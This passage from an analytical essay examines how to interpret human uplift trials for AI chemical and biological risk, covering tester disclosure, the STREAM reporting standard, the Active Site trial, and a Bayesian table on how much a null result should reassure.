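A reader can therefore assess the testers' training fairly well, their time partly and their motivation hardly at all. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* had to estimate how many experts took part. Its reviewers also objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk, although it gave outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks. An outside group helped run the plant disease exercise, but that isn't the same as checking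 the overall conclusion about risk.

Small differences in test conditions can also affect scores. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on an outside biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%, according to Infobae. Astra had been able to search the web during the test, but the models it was compared with had not.

STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every requirement with a trial in which ten students work for an afternoon. Disclosure lets readers allow for the differences between participants and real attackers, but it does not reduce them.

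### How much a null result should reassure

Even with full disclosure, it would be unclear what to conclude when a trial finds no significant uplift. Hong and colleagues warn that the Active Site result may not be a worst-case estimate. Active Site also argues that the data suggest, with some confidence, that the models had no large effect.

Luca Righetti, writing for METR, gives the result some weight because it led some forecasters to lower their estimates of the risk and showed how rarely novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. He would still treat trials as "first among equals" and keep looking at other evidence. He argues that if trials underestimate how much a model helps people in the real world, they can't be the only basis for judging risk. It is still unknown whether any error runs in that direction.

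Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge and poor benchmarks may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They conclude that language models can put into words much of the knowledge such a project needs.

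The example shows that it can be done, but not how many people tried something similar and failed. It also comes from chemistry, where Aum Shinrikyo succeeded too, so it is weak evidence about growing viruses.

Better support for their view comes from the Active Site trial. SecureBio and RAND have since analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the models often gave wrong advice, which suggests tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The wrong advice makes the result more believable as a description of mid-2025 models, because better participants would also have received some of it. But it also makes the result a poor guide to later models, which may make fewer mistakes.

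Some people go further and reject any reassuring trial because its participants are not attackers. Their strongest argument is about time, since every trial ends and a longer one might have found uplift. But by this standard no result could be reassuring, so a trial that raised no concern would tell a policymaker little.

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would give real attackers a large uplift. If that uplift appears among the participants, a trial detects it 73% of the time (Active Site's chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3). If there is no uplift, the trial wrongly detects one 2.5% of the time. But the participants may be so unlike attackers that the attackers' uplift doesn't appear in the trial.

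| Chance that the trial can't show attackers' uplift | Belief after no significant uplift | Belief after significant uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 88% |
| 50% | 14% | 79% |
| 90% | 19% | 49% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Somebody who thinks the trial has a 50% chance of missing the attackers' uplift should still lower their estimate from 20% to 14% after a null result. Only somebody certain that the trial would miss the uplift can ignore that result. The table also shows that sceptics can reasonably change their minds far more after a positive result than after a null one, so they aren't necessarily applying a double standard.

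The values in the last column are too high if a trial can find uplift that real attackers would not get, for example because the control group could not ask other people for help. Doubts about a trial's realism can therefore weaken an alarming result as well as a reassuring one.

Sceptics could make their position testable by stating in advance what would reassure them, such as a trial in which biology graduates work for six months with an expert prompter and still gain nothing. STREAM similarly requires developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they wrote this down beforehand.

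Righetti wants less to depend on a single trial. Safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to reveal a danger will have none ready. He wants companies to develop and test safeguards earlier, and to decide before a trial which results would require switching them on.
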